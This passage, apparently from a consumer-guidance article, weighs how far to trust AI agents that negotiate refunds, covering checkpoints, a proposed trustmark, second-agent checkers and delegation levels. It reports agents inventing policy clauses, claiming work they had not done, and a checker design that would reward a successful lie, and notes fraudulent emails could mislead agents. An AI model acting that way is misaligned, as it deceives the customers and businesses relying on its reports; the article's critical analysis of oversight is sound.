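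In the third round, 70% of participants wanted the agent to handle calls without them. They said that if they had to listen, they might as well make the call themselves. They also tended to forgive the agent for getting a date wrong, but not for inventing a policy clause. For a refund, the wrong date can be the worse error, because it may decide whether the shop owes anything.

In response, the students moved the checks to particular moments, so the customer would review the script before the call, confirm key actions during it, and receive a transcript afterwards. If the customer didn't respond to a question, the agent would put the employee on hold and eventually end the call. This seems a better use of the customer's attention than listening to the whole call, although the article reports no test of whether people caught more errors that way. It also moves some of the waiting from the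 customer to the employee.

### A label for loyal agents

Most customers won't read test reports, so a certification label could help them choose. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop on a possible "Loyal Agent" trustmark, which exists only as a mock-up. Participants disagreed about whether it should have three levels or a single pass mark, and whether a certified agent would have to advance the customer's interests or merely avoid harming them. They also didn't settle who would award it, though suggestions included Consumer Reports and a new professional association.

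The pass mark matters because, if the label required only that an agent do no harm, an agent that always accepted the first offer could earn it. Certifiers would also need to repeat their tests, because a maker can change the model behind an agent without changing its name. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* describes a later workshop on standards that included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Visa. Makers have information that the certifier needs, but they shouldn't choose the test cases.

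### Which evidence deserves the most weight

Until there is a label, customers have to use the evidence available. It deserves roughly this order of weight:

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | How agents compare on the same disputes | May cover other tasks or older models |
| Complete transcripts | Lies, leaks, wrong terms and missed replies | Can't show what the business would have paid |
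| Pay structure | Where the maker gains by acting against the customer | Can't show whether it does |
| Reputation | Failures that many users noticed | Misses poor bargaining and rewards popularity |
| The agent's own account | What the customer should check next | May be wrong in the same way as the work |

The order depends on the quality of each piece of evidence. Transcripts of ten refund disputes with the same shop are better evidence than an independent test of buying televisions. The transcripts have to be complete, because a summary of a phone call, such as Grok Bot's, is only the agent's own account. Instinct's agent gives no live view of its browser, which made the reviewer in Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* nervous. An agent that shows the actual messages is a better choice.

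Pay structure ranks above reputation because the customer can learn it before anything goes wrong, but customers can easily read too much into it. CBS News reports that shoppers who use Walmart's agent, Sparky, have baskets almost 40% larger than shoppers who browse normally. The agent may be persuading them to spend more, but people with more to buy may also be more likely to use it.

Fredrikson suggests asking an agent for a plain-language summary of how it did a task. This is easy and may reveal a step the customer didn't expect. But agents sometimes report work they haven't done, so the customer should check any important statement against the messages the agent sent or the bank account. A confident explanation shouldn't make the customer trust the agent much more, because a bad agent can write one too.

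### Using a second agent as a checker

The customer can have a second agent check each message against the receipt, the terms and the mandate before it is sent, instead of reading everything themselves. If this checker catches 80% of the mistakes that would lead to serious harm, Agent C's chance of causing that harm would fall from 10% to 2%. If the harm costs $500, this saves $40 on average, which is probably far more than the checks would cost.

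The benefit shrinks if both agents use the same model. If C misreads a warranty clause because of its model, a checker running on that model is likely to misread it too. Suppose half of C's mistakes are of this kind and the checker misses all of them. It then catches only 40% of C's mistakes, so the chance of harm falls only to 6% and the saving halves to $20. Seeing two agents agree may also make the customer more confident than before.

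A checker from another company avoids some of these shared mistakes, though two models trained on similar text may still have many in common. Its maker also has no stake in the first company's fee. Using the checker means a second company holds the customer's files, so it should get only the documents it needs. These should include the original receipt and policy, because a checker that reads only the first agent's summary can't discover what the summary left out. A fraudulent email could also mislead both agents, so neither should be able to move money without the customer's approval.

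Trust also depends on what the agent's checker looks for. Consumer Reports' *Students at Carnegie Mellon University Present Agentic AI Concept* describes the students' final design, a proposed system called FairPlay. One of its agents would judge each reply by how the business's employee responded, and the system would use that verdict to improve. Such a checker might help with persuasion, but it would rate a successful lie highly. A checker meant to protect the customer should test whether each statement matches the documents.

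A checker can point out that the agent took the first offer or never mentioned the warranty, even though it can't determine whether the shop would have paid more. Either finding may be enough to reopen the negotiation before the deal is final.

### How much to delegate

The stakes include both the sum in dispute and the worst the agent could do with its access. Even a $20 refund is high-stakes if the agent can read and send everything in the customer's email. The customer should therefore reduce the agent's access before deciding how closely to supervise it.

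| Dispute | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| A small entitlement that the business can verify, such as a missing parcel | The agent acts alone, with access to that order only |
| A concession worth up to a few hundred dollars, such as the coffee machine | The customer approves the facts, the opening message and any settlement |
| A large or sensitive claim, such as an insurance appeal | The customer approves every step or hires a person |
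| A claim that only the account holder can make, or one that depends on very private facts | The customer makes it, using the agent's notes |

An agent that acts alone needs a limit on how many messages it may send and a list of who may receive them. For a missing parcel, five messages to the shop and the courier should be plenty. The passenger in the Vals test set no such limits. Refunds should go only to the card used for the original payment, so that a fraudster can't redirect them.

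Approving every step is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than the customer's time is worth. Suppose a dispute needs 12 messages and each takes a minute to check. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $4. If the customer catches half of the serious mistakes, as people did in the Carnegie Mellon trial, checking saves an average of $5 with agent A and $25 with agent C. Reading every message is therefore barely worthwhile with A but clearly worthwhile with C. In a long dispute, the customer can concentrate on messages that contain a new fact, a threat or an acceptance.

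Some steps are easy to divide between the agent and the customer. The reviewer in Hindustan Times had OpenAI's Dots find the cancellation pages for several subscriptions, pressed each unsubscribe button herself, and then let the agent finish. For a refund, the agent could fill in the form and the customer could submit it.

Whether customers should do the whole job alone depends on how much their time is worth. If the coffee-machine customer has a 60% chance of getting $185, the expected refund is $111. Subtracting $40 for the two hours it would take leaves $71, less than with any of the three agents. For someone who doesn't mind spending the two hours, the value is the full $111, which is more than with B and nearly as much as with C. Customers can also do the talking and leave the preparation to the agent, as Lindsey did with his shirts. FairPlay includes policy cards and talking points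 for people who would rather make the call themselves.

A lawyer or medical billing specialist is worth hiring when the claim is large enough for the improved chance of success to justify the fee. If a specialist charges a flat $300 and would raise the chance of success from 50% to 70%, the fee pays for itself only if the claim exceeds $1,500. A lawyer also has duties of loyalty and confidentiality that none of the four sets of terms in Greenwood's survey includes. The agent can still organize the documents first to reduce what the professional charges.

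A dispute can also become riskier after it starts. The coffee-machine claim needs only three approvals until the agent finds the email about the machine falling off the counter. From then on, the customer should read every message before it goes to the shop.
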